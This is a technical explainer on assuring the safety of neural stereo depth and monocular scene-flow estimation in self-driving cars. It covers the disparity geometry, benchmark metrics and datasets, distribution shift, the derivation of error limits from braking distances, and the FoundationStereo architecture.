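# Safety assurance of learned stereo depth and monocular scene flow in self-driving cars

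## What is assured: depth and motion estimates outside the training data

Stereo depth estimation measures distance with two cameras that view the same scene from slightly different positions. Monocular scene flow estimation measures three-dimensional motion with one camera, from images taken a moment apart. Neural networks can do both, which makes them attractive to carmakers. The usual alternative, lidar, measures distance by timing laser pulses, but it is expensive and returns few points from distant objects (Yang, Song and colleagues, *DrivingStereo*, 2019). However, a network learns from examples, and a car on public roads will eventually meet a scene unlike any of them. Safety assurance is the work of establishing whether the estimates remain good enough to drive on in such scenes.

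### From images to braking

Estimating depth and motion is an early step in a longer process. The cameras record perhaps ten or more images a second. Perception software computes a distance for each pixel and a movement for each visible point, then groups the points into objects, such as a slowing van 40 metres ahead. Prediction software extrapolates the van's position over the next few seconds. A planner then chooses a path and speed that stay clear of the van, and a controller converts the plan into steering and brake pressure.

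If the estimated distance is too long, the planner brakes late, and if it is too short, the car brakes unnecessarily and endangers whoever is driving behind. Motion errors do similar harm, because the right response depends on whether the vehicle ahead is pulling away, standing still or coming closer. Yang and colleagues suggest that, roughly, accuracy at long range helps the car to set its speed, while accuracy on moving objects in the foreground matters more for avoiding obstacles. Later steps can reduce an error by averaging over several frames or checking against radar, but they can also make it worse, and the depth map alone isn't enough to tell which will happen.

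### Distance from two views

The two cameras of a stereo rig sit side by side, a fixed distance apart. The same lamp post therefore appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the left and right images, and the offset between them, in pixels, is its disparity. Near things have large disparities and far things small ones. Stereo matching is the search for the disparity of every pixel. Software first warps the two images so that matching points lie on the same row, a step called rectification, and the search then runs along that row. Similar triangles give the distance:

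Z = fB / d

Stereo depth is calculated as Z = fB/d, where Z is the distance in metres, f the focal length in pixels, B the spacing of the cameras in metres and d the disparity in pixels. *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun) reports a spacing of about 54 centimetres for KITTI, a widely used set of road recordings. With a focal length of 700 pixels, close to what the cameras' 90-degree lenses imply, fB is 378, so a disparity of 10 pixels means a distance of 37.8 metres. If the network returns 9 pixels instead, the calculated distance is 42 metres, and the same one-pixel error causes a larger distance error the farther away the object is.

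The equation holds in any weather and any country. What can go wrong away from the training data is d, which the network has to estimate. (A knock to the cameras can also spoil the calibration behind f and B, but that is an ordinary mechanical fault.)

### Motion, and the scale that one camera cannot supply

Optical flow is the two-dimensional movement of each pixel between two frames. Scene flow is the three-dimensional movement of each visible point. *A Large Dataset to Train Convolutional Networks for Disparity, Optical Flow* (Mayer, Ilg and colleagues, 2015) describes optical flow as the projection of scene flow onto the image plane. Some of the movement comes from the car that carries the camera, and is called ego-motion. A parked van comes 1.5 metres nearer between frames if the car drives towards it at 15 metres per second and records ten frames a second. The network in *Zero-Shot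 Monocular Scene Flow Estimation in the Wild* (Liang, Badki and colleagues, 2025) outputs camera motion and object motion together, as one three-dimensional offset per pixel. To find out whether the van itself is moving, the ego-motion must be subtracted, so any error in the ego-motion estimate becomes an error in the van's estimated speed.

With two cameras, scene flow can be calculated from the disparities at both moments and the optical flow between them, although Mayer and colleagues warn that a small error in the optical flow can produce a large one in the three-dimensional vector. The problem is worse with one camera, because the images alone don't determine the scale of the scene. A point at sideways position X and distance Z appears at image position x = fX/Z, where f is the focal length. Multiplying every length in the scene by ten, including movements, leaves x unchanged. A model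 car 4 metres away moving at 1 metre per second therefore gives a stationary camera the same pair of images as a car ten times its size, 40 metres away, moving at 10 metres per second.

Stereo avoids this problem because B is a known length in metres. A single moving camera can get a length from the wheel sensors, which measure how far the car has travelled, but without further assumptions this fixes the scale only of stationary objects. For another moving car, the network must rely on what it has learned about the usual size of cars and lanes. Liang and colleagues call the problem ill-posed and rely on learning to resolve the ambiguity. Single-camera estimates therefore probably depend more on the training data than stereo estimates do, which makes them harder to assure in a new place.

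### How researchers score an estimate

Three measures recur in the literature. End-point error (EPE) is the average distance between estimated and true values, in pixels for disparity and in metres for scene flow. BP-X is the share of pixels whose disparity error exceeds X pixels. D1 is the share whose disparity error exceeds both 3 pixels and 5% of the true disparity. *FoundationStereo* (Wen, Trepte and colleagues, 2025) uses all three for stereo.

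A mean end-point error (EPE) of half a pixel may mean that every pixel is off by half a pixel, or that 99% are exact and the rest are off by 50 pixels, which could be a missed pedestrian. BP-X and D1 measure the share of pixels whose error exceeds a threshold, but not by how much.

D1 also allows large depth errors for distant objects. Objects more than about 6 metres from KITTI's cameras have disparities below 60 pixels, so 5 per cent of the disparity is less than 3 pixels and only the 3-pixel limit matters. An estimate of 7.5 pixels where the true disparity is 10 counts as correct, although it places a car 50 metres away instead of 38. The limit was not derived from an analysis of driving. Geiger and colleagues made 3 pixels their default because it allows for almost all the calibration and laser errors in their reference data.

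For motion, KITTI's *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015* applies the same rule to disparity in the first frame (D1), disparity in the second (D2) and optical flow (Fl). A pixel that fails any of the three counts towards the scene flow error (SF). In autumn 2026 the leading entry, which uses stereo, had an SF of 3.31%, while EMR-MSF, which uses one camera, had 19.74%. Some of that gap may come from EMR-MSF's training without labelled motion, but much of it must come from the lack of a second camera.

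### Where the true values come from

All of these scores presuppose reference values, or ground truth, and each way of obtaining them leaves something out.

Rendering gives the cleanest ground truth. The software stores the position of every point in the scene, so it can output exact disparity and motion for every pixel, even where another object is about to hide the point. Mayer and colleagues made the Scene Flow dataset this way. It has more than 35,000 stereo frames in three parts: FlyingThings3D, in which everyday objects fly along random paths; Monkaa, adapted from an animated film; and Driving, a street scene that resembles KITTI. The dataset shares its name with the quantity scene flow, but a stereo network "trained on Scene Flow" has usually learned to estimate only disparity, not motion. In *Virtual KITTI 2*, Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020) rebuilt five KITTI sequences in a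 game engine and rendered each again in fog, rain and different light, and with the camera turned.

KITTI's ground truth relies on lidar. The 2012 stereo set has 194 training and 195 test pairs. For each image, Geiger and colleagues merged the laser scans from the five frames before and five after, projected the points into the image, and deleted ambiguous regions such as windows and fences by hand. About half the pixels have a ground-truth value. The researchers also dropped badly lit scenes, including tunnels. The 2015 set has 200 training and 200 test scenes and adds moving cars. Its makers approximated the cars' surfaces by fitting computer models to the laser points.

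DrivingStereo is a much larger set of real road images, with 174,437 training and 7,751 test pairs. Its download page, *A Large-Scale Dataset for Stereo Matching in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2019), also offers 500 frames each of sunny, cloudy, foggy and rainy weather. To clean the labels, Yang and colleagues kept a laser value only where a small stereo network gave nearly the same disparity. This removes smeared points from moving objects, but it probably also removes the pixels an assessor most wants to keep, those where stereo networks tend to fail.

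The remaining datasets are small. Middlebury has 15 training and 15 test pairs of indoor scenes, some of them repeated with altered exposure, lighting or rectification. Its very accurate values come from structured light, which is a set of patterns projected onto the objects. ETH3D has a few dozen greyscale pairs from indoors and outdoors. *Booster* (2023) has 606 images with many transparent and mirror-like surfaces, and leaves outdoor scenes to future work. Such scenes would be useful because glass is also a gap in the road data. KITTI has no values for windows, which its makers deleted. Mayer and colleagues rendered car windows in Scene Flow as fully transparent, so the "true" depth of a windscreen there is the depth of whatever lies behind it.

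### Distribution shift and zero-shot tests

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Different kinds of shift require different tests.

Road scenes can differ from the training data in appearance, geometry, camera setup or traffic. Fog and darkness change a street's appearance but not its shape. *RobuSTereo* (2025) attributes poor performance in bad weather to noise in the features, the numerical descriptions of image patches that a network compares between the left and right images. Road images nearly always have sky at the top, road at the bottom and walls or parked vehicles at the sides, and *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow* (2018) reports that training on images with this layout greatly improves results on KITTI. A network that has learned this layout may do worse on a steep ramp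 or in front of an overturned lorry. The cameras can also differ in spacing, lens, height or angle. *StereoCarla* (2025) varies the spacing, viewpoint and placement of its simulated cameras because training data have been too uniform for models to generalise well. Traffic can differ in what is on the road and how it moves. KITTI's 2012 stereo images show static surroundings, and nobody crosses the road in the Driving part of Scene Flow.

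Virtual KITTI 2 lets a tester vary one condition at a time. Cabon and colleagues took GANet, a stereo network already tuned to KITTI, and ran it on the same five drives under each condition. In the first drive, the average disparity error rose from 0.99 pixels in the plain copy to 1.43 in fog and 1.45 in rain, while morning and sunset light made almost no difference. Their conclusion that only fog and rain significantly harm this network does not fully match their results for another drive, where turning the camera 30 degrees to the right raised the error from 1.77 to 3.08 pixels, more than fog or rain did. A turned camera also captures a different part of the street, so even in a simulator it is hard to separate the effect of the camera change from that of the changed geometry.

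The same experiments included SfmLearner, which estimates depth and ego-motion from one camera. Turning the camera 15 degrees to the left made its ego-motion error about ten times larger on the first drive in the older version of the dataset. Presumably the network had learned that a camera always points where the car is going.

A zero-shot test scores a network on a dataset that contributed no images to its training. This is stricter than the older practice of tuning a network on each benchmark before scoring it there. Liang and colleagues, for example, report an EPE on KITTI of 0.452 metres for their full model and 0.641 metres for a version trained without KITTI. However, the training data in a zero-shot test can still closely resemble the test data. Wen and colleagues report a zero-shot D1 of 2.8% on KITTI 2015 for a network whose training data included Virtual KITTI 2, a copy of KITTI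 drives, and Scene Flow, whose Driving part imitates KITTI's camera spacing, focal length and lighting. The result meets the usual definition of zero-shot, but it is unclear how accurate the network would be on roads that do not look like KITTI.

### From a score to a claim about use

The operational design domain of a self-driving system is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light its makers designed it for. The system has to be safe across that domain, but a benchmark average describes a particular collection of images and weights every labelled pixel equally.

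Yang and colleagues counted those pixels in KITTI 2015. More than 80% lie within 40 metres, 54% are ground and 0.04% are people. A network could get every person wrong and its D1 would rise by at most 0.04 percentage points. Vehicles make up about 18%, but the error rate on them can also be much higher than the total. For the leading scene flow method on KITTI's ranking, the 3.31% breaks down into 2.09% for the background and 9.42% for the foreground. A score averaged over separate scenes also cannot distinguish an error in a single frame, which may do no harm, from the same error over two seconds of driving, which may cause a collision.

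An assurance claim has to specify a use, the evidence for that use and the limits of that evidence. For example, a claim might be that on dry dual carriageways in daylight, at up to 100 km/h, the estimates are accurate enough, often enough, for the planner to stop the car short of a stationary vehicle in its lane. A low D1 on KITTI would be a small part of the evidence. The claim does not cover rain or pedestrians, so an assessor can ask what prevents the car from driving in rain.

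An engineer first works out from the braking task how large an error in distance is acceptable, and uses that limit to choose a stereo network and a scene flow network. The engineer then tests the networks in bad weather and poor light, and after that on difficult surfaces, shapes and camera set-ups. Next, the engineer puts the errors from these tests into a simulation to see how the planner responds. These steps will miss some failures, so the car also needs a way to detect unreliable estimates while it drives. The safety argument, with the standards that govern it, comes last because it can be no stronger than the results it is based on.

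## Setting the allowed error from the braking task

Stopping behind a stationary obstacle is one of the hardest routine tasks for a distance estimate. An engineer can calculate the stopping distance from the car's speed, brakes and delays, and then work out how far off the distance estimate can be before the car hits the obstacle.

### From pixels to metres

Stereo distance is Z = fB/d, so a small change in d moves Z by the slope of that curve, which is fB/d². Substituting d = fB/Z gives the depth error ΔZ that results from a disparity error Δd:

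ΔZ ≈ Z²Δd/(fB)

*Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) derives the same relation and treats Δd as roughly constant at all distances, at about 0.1 pixels for cameras that rely on ambient light. The depth error in metres then grows with the square of the distance, so it quadruples when the distance doubles.

For a rig with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.5 metres apart, fB is 500. At 50 metres the true disparity is 10 pixels, and an estimate of 9 gives 55.6 metres. At 100 metres the true disparity is 5 pixels, and an estimate of 4 gives 125 metres. The formula predicts errors of 5 and 20 metres instead of 5.6 and 25 because depth changes faster as disparity shrinks. Estimates one pixel too large give 45.5 and 83.3 metres, so a one-pixel error changes the depth more when it makes the car brake late.

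*Pseudo-LiDAR++* (2019) reports that, with KITTI's cameras, a disparity error of one pixel causes a depth error of 0.1 metres at a distance of 5 metres and 5.8 metres at 50 metres. Networks trained to minimise disparity error over-optimise the near range. The paper found that training on depth error instead gave much smaller errors far away while losing little accuracy close up. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says motorway driving requires a range of more than 200 metres. At 200 metres, its example rig has a disparity of 2.5 pixels, and underestimating that by one pixel gives a depth of 333 metres. Doubling the product of focal length and baseline (fB), by using a longer lens or placing the cameras further apart, would halve the depth error for a given disparity error.

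### Stopping from 100 km/h

US regulators also test at this speed. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out their rule, FMVSS 127, which requires a car to avoid touching the vehicle ahead in track tests at up to 100 km/h. Carmakers call that unrealistic, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a machine-translated Reuters report. On 24 November 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speed and in low light.

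At 100 km/h a car covers 27.78 metres per second. Suppose the brakes take hold 0.5 seconds after the camera's exposure, and the car then slows at a constant 6 m/s².

- Distance covered during the delay: 27.78 × 0.5 = 13.9 m
- Braking distance, v²/(2a): 27.78² / (2 × 6) = 64.3 m
- Stopping distance: 78.2 m

Suppose the estimated disparity is always one pixel too small, and the planner brakes at the last possible moment, when the estimated distance reaches 78.2 metres. The estimated disparity is then 6.39 pixels, so the true disparity is 7.39 pixels and the true distance is 67.6 metres. The car travels 13.9 metres during the delay, which leaves 53.7 metres for braking, but it needs 64.3 metres to stop. It therefore hits the obstacle at √(27.78² − 2 × 6 × 53.7) ≈ 11.3 m/s, or about 40 km/h.

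The example assumes a straight, level road, no safety margin, no other sensor and no harder braking. A real planner would recalculate as the car approached. The depth error shrinks from 10.6 metres at the start to about 2 metres when the obstacle is 30 metres away, so the planner would detect that the gap was too short and brake harder. Stopping within 53.7 metres requires a deceleration of 7.2 m/s² from the outset, which good tyres can manage on dry tarmac, and more if the correction comes late. A wet road may not provide enough grip. If the surface allows only 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 110 metres and the same one-pixel error leaves the car 20 metres short of the distance it needs.

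For braking, a constant error is probably also worse than a random one of the same size, although *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (2026) describes precision (repeatability), rather than accuracy (systematic bias), as usually the quantity of interest in stereo. In the model in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), the car starts full braking the first time an estimated distance falls below a threshold, and it has a buffer of extra distance in which to get such an estimate. With a 20-metre buffer and ten estimates a second, a car at 100 km/h gets seven estimates within the buffer. If each has an independent 10% chance of being dangerously long, all seven will be too long in one approach in ten million. If a single cause with the same 10% chance, such as a knocked camera, lengthens all seven, they will all be too long in one approach in ten.

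### What D1 tolerates at a distance

For a distant obstacle, only D1's 3-pixel limit matters. If the example rig estimates a disparity of 7.1 pixels instead of 10 for an obstacle at 50 metres, the estimate is 2.9 pixels too small and places the obstacle at 70.4 metres, but D1 still counts it as correct. If the same disparity error persisted in the braking example, the obstacle would be 53.8 metres away when the planner's figure was 78.2 metres, and the car would hit it at about 62 km/h, even though the network could have a D1 of zero. Beyond 167 metres, the true disparity is less than 3 pixels, so even an estimate of zero, which places the obstacle infinitely far away, counts as correct.

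D1 is more useful at short range. A disparity three pixels too small turns 10 metres into 10.6 metres, so a low D1 is fair evidence that the car can judge its distance from a vehicle in a slow queue. For a distant obstacle, a low D1 excludes only gross errors and cannot show that the car would stop in time. A stricter threshold only partly solves this, because a disparity one pixel too small at 100 metres already adds 25 metres. Yang and colleagues proposed plotting the error against distance, because an overall average hides errors at long range. A tester needs that curve for the objects that matter, along with the sign of the error, which EPE, BP-X and D1 all discard.

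### Speed from successive distances

Distance alone is enough for a stationary obstacle, because the car can measure its own speed at the wheels. For a moving vehicle the planner also needs the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks. The simplest estimate subtracts one depth from the next and divides by the time between them, Δt. If the two depth errors are independent and each has a standard deviation (a typical size) of σ_Z, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the speed is

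σ_v = √2·σ_Z/Δt

A disparity error of 0.1 pixels gives a depth error σ_Z of 0.5 metres at a distance of 50 metres. With frames 0.1 seconds apart, the speed error is 7.1 m/s. At 100 metres, σ_Z is 2 metres and the speed error is 28 m/s, as large as the car's own speed. Comparing frames a full second apart cuts the speed errors to 0.7 and 2.8 m/s, but the result is then an average over that second, so it lags by about half a second. If the vehicle ahead has started braking at 6 m/s², this lag makes the estimate off by about 3 m/s.

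Errors that persist from frame to frame behave differently. If the disparity is always one pixel too small, the estimated distance at 50 metres is 11% too long. The closing speed calculated from successive depths is 23% too high, because the distance error shrinks as the car approaches, making the estimated distance fall faster than the true distance. The time to collision, which is distance divided by closing speed, is therefore 10% too short. A planner that relies on that time would brake early, while one that combines the same distance with the wheel speed would brake late. The allowed error therefore depends on which quantities the planner uses.

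### Errors in monocular scene flow

A single camera adds a scale error. If the network makes the whole scene 25% too large, a car 40 metres away and closing at 10 m/s appears to be 50 metres away and closing at 12.5 m/s. The time to collision is still 4 seconds. Unlike independent errors, a shared scale error changes every relative speed by the same percentage, whatever the distance or frame rate, so a car that keeps pace still appears to keep pace. Averaging over frames does not remove the scale error.

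The danger arises when the planner combines the camera's distance estimate with the true speed from the wheels. In the 100 km/h example, overestimating the distance by 25% leads to a collision at about 49 km/h. Liang and colleagues report that their network, trained without KITTI data, has an average depth error of 25.6% on KITTI, which falls to 11.6% when they correct the scale. Much of the error is therefore a shared scale factor, and a car might remove some of it by comparing the network's ego-motion estimate with the wheel speed. The remaining 11.6% would still be about 8 metres in the braking example.

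Scene flow scores are in metres per frame, so they also need converting to speeds. Assuming frames 0.1 seconds apart, the same network's zero-shot EPE of 0.641 metres corresponds to 6.4 m/s, and training on KITTI lowers that to 4.5 m/s. These figures include sideways error as well as error in closing speed, and they average over the background, where errors may be larger or smaller than on vehicles.

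Suppose, as a bad case, that the whole 6.4 m/s error falls along the line of sight to the car 40 metres away. If the estimated closing speed is too high, the estimated time to collision drops from 4 seconds to 2.4. If it is too low, the estimated time rises to 11 seconds, and the planner may not brake. When the true closing speed is below 6.4 m/s, an error of this size can make an approaching vehicle appear to pull away.

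Later checks may miss errors in the estimated speeds of other vehicles, which determine braking times and safe following distances. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes tests of plausibility checks using artificial errors in these speeds. The checks caught brief errors above 2 m/s, because such errors implied impossible accelerations, but caught lasting errors reliably only above 6 m/s.

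### Delay as distance travelled

At 100 km/h the car travels 2.8 metres during every tenth of a second of processing. The stereo network that Wen and colleagues describe takes 0.7 seconds to process a KITTI-sized image on an A100, a data-centre processor, and the car travels 19.4 metres in that time. Among the scene flow entries on KITTI, the top entry takes 0.17 seconds, or 4.7 metres of travel, and the single-camera EMR-MSF takes 0.25 seconds, or 6.9 metres. The third-placed entry takes 3 seconds, during which the car travels 83 metres, more than its stopping distance. These times allow only a rough comparison, because the hardware differs between entries and is probably not what a car would carry.

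In the braking example, the car lost 10.6 metres to the one-pixel error, a distance it covers in 0.38 seconds. A slower network that removed the error would gain nothing if it added more than 0.38 seconds of delay. However, a planner that has the image's capture time can subtract the distance travelled since then, so a constant delay shortens the useful range by a predictable amount. The planner cannot correct in this way for an occasional long delay or a disparity error of unknown size.

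Brake tests do not include this delay. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed measuring the stopping distance of driverless cars from the moment the electronic brake command is sent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*. The distance the car travels while its perception software runs must be added to that measurement.

### Missed obstacles

A stereo network returns a disparity for every pixel, so it misses an obstacle by giving it the depth of the road or scenery behind it. *Estimation of Closest In-Path Vehicle (CIPV) by Low-Channel LiDAR and Camera Sensor* (2021) shows how late detection increases the braking required. In its test, a car approached a stopped vehicle at 100 km/h, and the lidar recognised the vehicle only at 30 metres. Stopping 10 metres short of the vehicle would then have required a deceleration of 19.29 m/s², about twice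 what ordinary tyres can deliver. The camera had recognised the vehicle earlier, and the car stopped with an average deceleration of 7.72 m/s².

A brief miss may do no harm if the car has already seen the obstacle. *The missing link* (2021) considers a car that brakes comfortably to stop 4 metres behind a stationary vehicle. If braking is interrupted, the car must brake harder afterwards, and it can't avoid a collision once the remaining distance falls below v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its maximum deceleration. In the example, an interruption of five frames at ten frames a second is enough to cause a collision. The tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so a collision requires 14 consecutive misses. The tracker can't compensate for misses if the network has never detected the obstacle.

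The allowed rate of misses depends on the failure rate allowed for the whole car. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates the perception errors compatible with a target failure rate (MTBF stands for mean time between failures). For motorway driving, it estimates that 19.9% of severe perception errors can become vehicle failures, which would allow about five such errors for each permitted failure. The calculation assumes that misses are equally likely at all speeds. The paper acknowledges that this may not hold, since distant objects are easier to miss and matter more at high speed. The assumption looks especially weak for stereo, because depth errors grow quickly with distance.

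### Phantom obstacles

A phantom obstacle, which the system reports where the road is clear, makes the car brake needlessly and can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, one second, or 28 metres, apart. The front car brakes fully for a phantom, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds. With equal brakes, that driver needs a gap of 42 metres to avoid a collision, so the second car hits the first.

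Such braking occurs on real roads. Land Line's *NHTSA* lists false activations that truck drivers blame on the shadows of overpasses and on guardrails in bends. NHTSA has received 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks, and some of these trucks stopped completely in the travel lane. The complaints are not specific to learned stereo, but they show why false activations must be rare even when the miss rate is low. FMVSS 127 includes two false activation tests, which can cover only a few of the possible causes.

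Reducing missed obstacles tends to increase phantom ones, and vice versa. A planner that brakes as soon as one estimate puts an obstacle close ahead will catch more real obstacles but also brake for more phantoms. Waiting for three more frames filters out brief phantoms, but at 100 km/h the car travels another 8.3 metres in that time. Missed and phantom obstacles therefore need separate limits. Metrics such as those in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) score a missed obstacle by the braking it demands and a phantom by the braking it wrongly causes.

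### Limits for a tester

Suppose the planner keeps a margin of 5 metres and starts braking when the estimated distance equals the stopping distance S plus 5. The largest safe disparity error is then fB/S − fB/(S + 5). The limits below assume the example rig, a 0.5-second delay and braking at 6 m/s². They apply to the obstacle as a whole, for instance to the median disparity over its pixels. For another rig, the disparity limits scale with fB.

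The last column expresses the same 5 metres as extra delay, so a system cannot use both allowances in full. For the slower car, which holds a steady speed, the 2.3 m/s limit equals 0.23 metres per frame at ten frames a second, about a third of the zero-shot EPE above. The limit on phantoms is a design choice that allows a loss of about 4 km/h. At 130 km/h, the disparity limit is one-twentieth of the 3 pixels that D1 allows.

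| What is ahead | Car's speed | Latest distance to start braking | Largest permitted error | Or extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian standing in the lane | 50 km/h | 23 m | Disparity 3.9 pixels too small | 0.36 s |
| Stationary car | 80 km/h | 52 m | Disparity 0.84 pixels too small | 0.23 s |
| Stationary car | 100 km/h | 78 m | Disparity 0.38 pixels too small | 0.18 s |
| Stationary car | 130 km/h | 127 m | Disparity 0.15 pixels too small | 0.14 s |
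| Car travelling at 60 km/h | 100 km/h | 16 m | Closing speed 2.3 m/s too low | 0.45 s |
| Clear lane | 100 km/h | No braking needed | Phantom within 83 m that causes 0.2 s of full braking | Not applicable |

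## Choosing a stereo depth model: why zero-shot models transfer

A network that stays within the braking limits on one set of roads may exceed them on another. Engineers used to handle this by training the network further on labelled images from the place where it would work, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning requires lidar recordings from every new area, and no collection covers every road. Zero-shot networks are supposed to work without it. Before choosing one, an engineer needs to know how far the published tests support that claim and whether the network runs fast enough in a car.

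### Matching and recognition

An object detector assigns names, so it needs training examples of each kind of object. If it was never trained on sofas, it may miss a sofa lying on a motorway. Stereo matching can measure the distance to the sofa without identifying it. The two cameras photograph the sofa at the same moment and in the same light, so a patch of its fabric in the left image has a near-copy somewhere on the same row of the right image. In any country, the network has to find that copy, and Z = fB/d then gives the distance.

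This is a good reason to expect matching to transfer better than recognition, but the equation covers only the last step. To find the copy, the network uses learned features and learned rules for choosing between patches that match about equally well, as many do on a blank wall or a row of identical railings. Both can fit the training images too closely.

### Why one synthetic dataset was not enough

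For years researchers trained stereo networks on the synthetic Scene Flow dataset and then fine-tuned them on each benchmark. The accuracy of LightStereo-L, a small and fast network, depended heavily on that fine-tuning. *Fast-FoundationStereo* (Wen, Dewan and Birchfield, 2025) reports a D1 of 12.08% on KITTI 2015 for the network trained on Scene Flow alone. *Lite Any Stereo V2* (Jing, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists a D1 of 1.93% for the network's fine-tuned entry on KITTI's own ranking. The two figures come from different images, but the sixfold gap is too large for that to explain.

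Wen and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of older networks to their structure, their training data, or both, noting that the Scene Flow dataset has only about 40,000 pairs. Their experiments suggest that the data mattered more, at least on roads. When they retrained IGEV on their new dataset instead of Scene Flow, its D1 fell from 5.2% to 3.2% on KITTI 2012 and from 5.7% to 4.7% on KITTI 2015. LightStereo-L improved more in the Fast-FoundationStereo experiments, where training on a large mixture of rendered and real images reduced its D1 on KITTI 2015 from 12.08% to 4.51%.

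Changing the network's structure while keeping the old training data improved accuracy less. Wen and colleagues' network, FoundationStereo, has a D1 of 4.9% on KITTI 2015 when trained on Scene Flow alone, compared with 5.1% for the best older network in their comparison. The new structure made a bigger difference indoors, where it cut BP-2 on Middlebury from 7.5% to 5.5%.

### How FoundationStereo works

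FoundationStereo first passes each image through two networks. One is Depth Anything V2, which estimates depth from a single image and was trained, according to Wen and colleagues, on an internet-scale set of real images. The other is a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image to pick up fine detail. FoundationStereo takes the internal features of Depth Anything V2 from just before its output layer, shrinks them to a quarter of the image's resolution, and joins them to the convolutional features. It does not use the depth estimate itself, because a single image leaves the scale unknown. Training adjusts the convolutional network but keeps the weights of Depth Anything V2 fixed.

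The next step builds a cost volume, a table of how well each pixel matches each candidate disparity. For every candidate, the software shifts the right image's features sideways by that amount and compares them with the left image's. At a quarter of the full resolution, a KITTI image has about 94 rows and 310 columns. The default disparity limit of 416 pixels gives 104 candidates, so the table has roughly three million cells. Each cell holds eight similarity scores and a compressed copy of both sets of features, so later steps can still use the information from Depth Anything V2.

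Many of the raw scores are misleading because one patch of tarmac looks much like another. FoundationStereo therefore filters the table in two parallel branches and adds the results. One branch uses convolutions over neighbouring pixels and neighbouring candidates. A standard 3 × 3 × 3 filter spans only three candidates, and enlarging it to 5 × 5 × 5 needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte processor could handle. Wen and colleagues instead split the filter into a 3 × 3 part across the image and a part that spans 17 candidates along the disparities. Together, the two parts use 26 weights, one fewer than the 3 × 3 × 3 filter. The other branch is a transformer, a network that compares every item in a sequence with every other. Here the items are all the candidates for one location, so the branch can compare matches that lie far apart in disparity.

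The network then turns the filtered scores into weights that sum to one and takes the weighted average of the candidates as its first estimate. This average can fall between two good answers. Suppose a pixel lies on the edge of a van 12.5 metres from the car, and the wall behind the van is 62.5 metres from the car. With the earlier example rig, the two disparities are 40 and 8 pixels. If each receives half the weight, the estimate is 24 pixels, which puts the surface at 20.8 metres, in the empty space between the van and the wall.

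Refinement is meant to correct such estimates. A small recurrent network runs 32 times, carrying a memory from one run to the next. In each run, it looks up the matching scores around the current estimate and uses them, along with features of the left image, including those from Depth Anything V2, to add a correction. A last step enlarges the result to full resolution. The repeated lookups improve accuracy but take time, so the faster successors use fewer of them.

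### What the monocular prior adds

The features from Depth Anything V2 supply a monocular prior, which is knowledge of scene shape learned from single images. The prior matters most where matching is ambiguous. In examples from Wen and colleagues, the network without the prior gets the depth wrong for a lamp lit differently in the two images and for the dark sound hole of a guitar, but the estimates look right when the prior is added. On a road, the plain side of a white trailer or the shadow beneath a lorry would pose a similar problem. A single image shows that the trailer's side is one flat surface, so the network can infer the depth of the middle from the edges, which are easy to match.

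Wen and colleagues compared ways of including the prior by training on 100,000 of their rendered pairs and measuring BP-2 on Middlebury. The chosen design, which combines a frozen Depth Anything V2 with a convolutional network, scored 1.97%. Removing the convolutional network raised the error to 6.48%, presumably because the features of Depth Anything V2 lack the fine detail that matching needs. Letting training alter Depth Anything V2 doubled the error to 3.94%. The researchers think training on stereo pairs corrupts what the network had learned from a much larger set of images. A carmaker that fine-tunes the whole network on its own recordings could do the same damage, and might not notice if it tests only on similar recordings.

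The prior also weakens the argument from geometry. When matching gives a clear answer, the sofa's distance follows from the two images. Otherwise, the estimate depends on how closely the scene resembles the images Depth Anything V2 learned from, as it would with one camera. The depth map doesn't show which pixels were estimated which way. Anyone who relies on the argument from geometry in a safety case therefore has to show that it holds for the surfaces that matter, and mirrors and glass are obvious ones to check.

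### The training data

Most of FoundationStereo's training data is new. Wen and colleagues rendered a million stereo pairs, randomly varying the camera spacing, focal length, viewpoint, lighting and arrangement of objects. In some scenes, objects fly chaotically in front of a plain background, while in others they drop into realistic surroundings and settle under gravity. Varying the cameras should help the network work with a carmaker's own rig, because it isn't trained on a single fixed spacing.

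The realistic scenes include a driving type, with vehicles, people, poles, signs and speed bumps. But the example surroundings are a factory, a hospital, an attic, an office, a grocery store and a warehouse, and the objects include forklifts and floor tape. An assessor should therefore not count all of the million pairs as road scenes. The lighting ranges from day to night, but the description mentions no rain or fog.

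Training also used six existing datasets: Scene Flow, Sintel, CREStereo, FallingThings, InStereo2K and Virtual KITTI 2. InStereo2K consists of about 2,000 real indoor pairs, and the other five are rendered. Adding the new dataset to these six lowered BP-2 on Middlebury from 2.34% to 1.15%. In the smaller experiment, the network's new components lowered BP-2 by less, from 2.48% to 1.97%.

With one set of weights for all four datasets, the fully trained network has a D1 of 2.3% on KITTI 2012 and 2.8% on KITTI 2015, a BP-2 of 1.1% on Middlebury, and a BP-1 of 0.5% on ETH3D. Selective-IGEV, a strong earlier network that could be trained on any data outside the four benchmarks, had higher error rates of 3.2%, 4.5%, 7.5% and 3.4% respectively.

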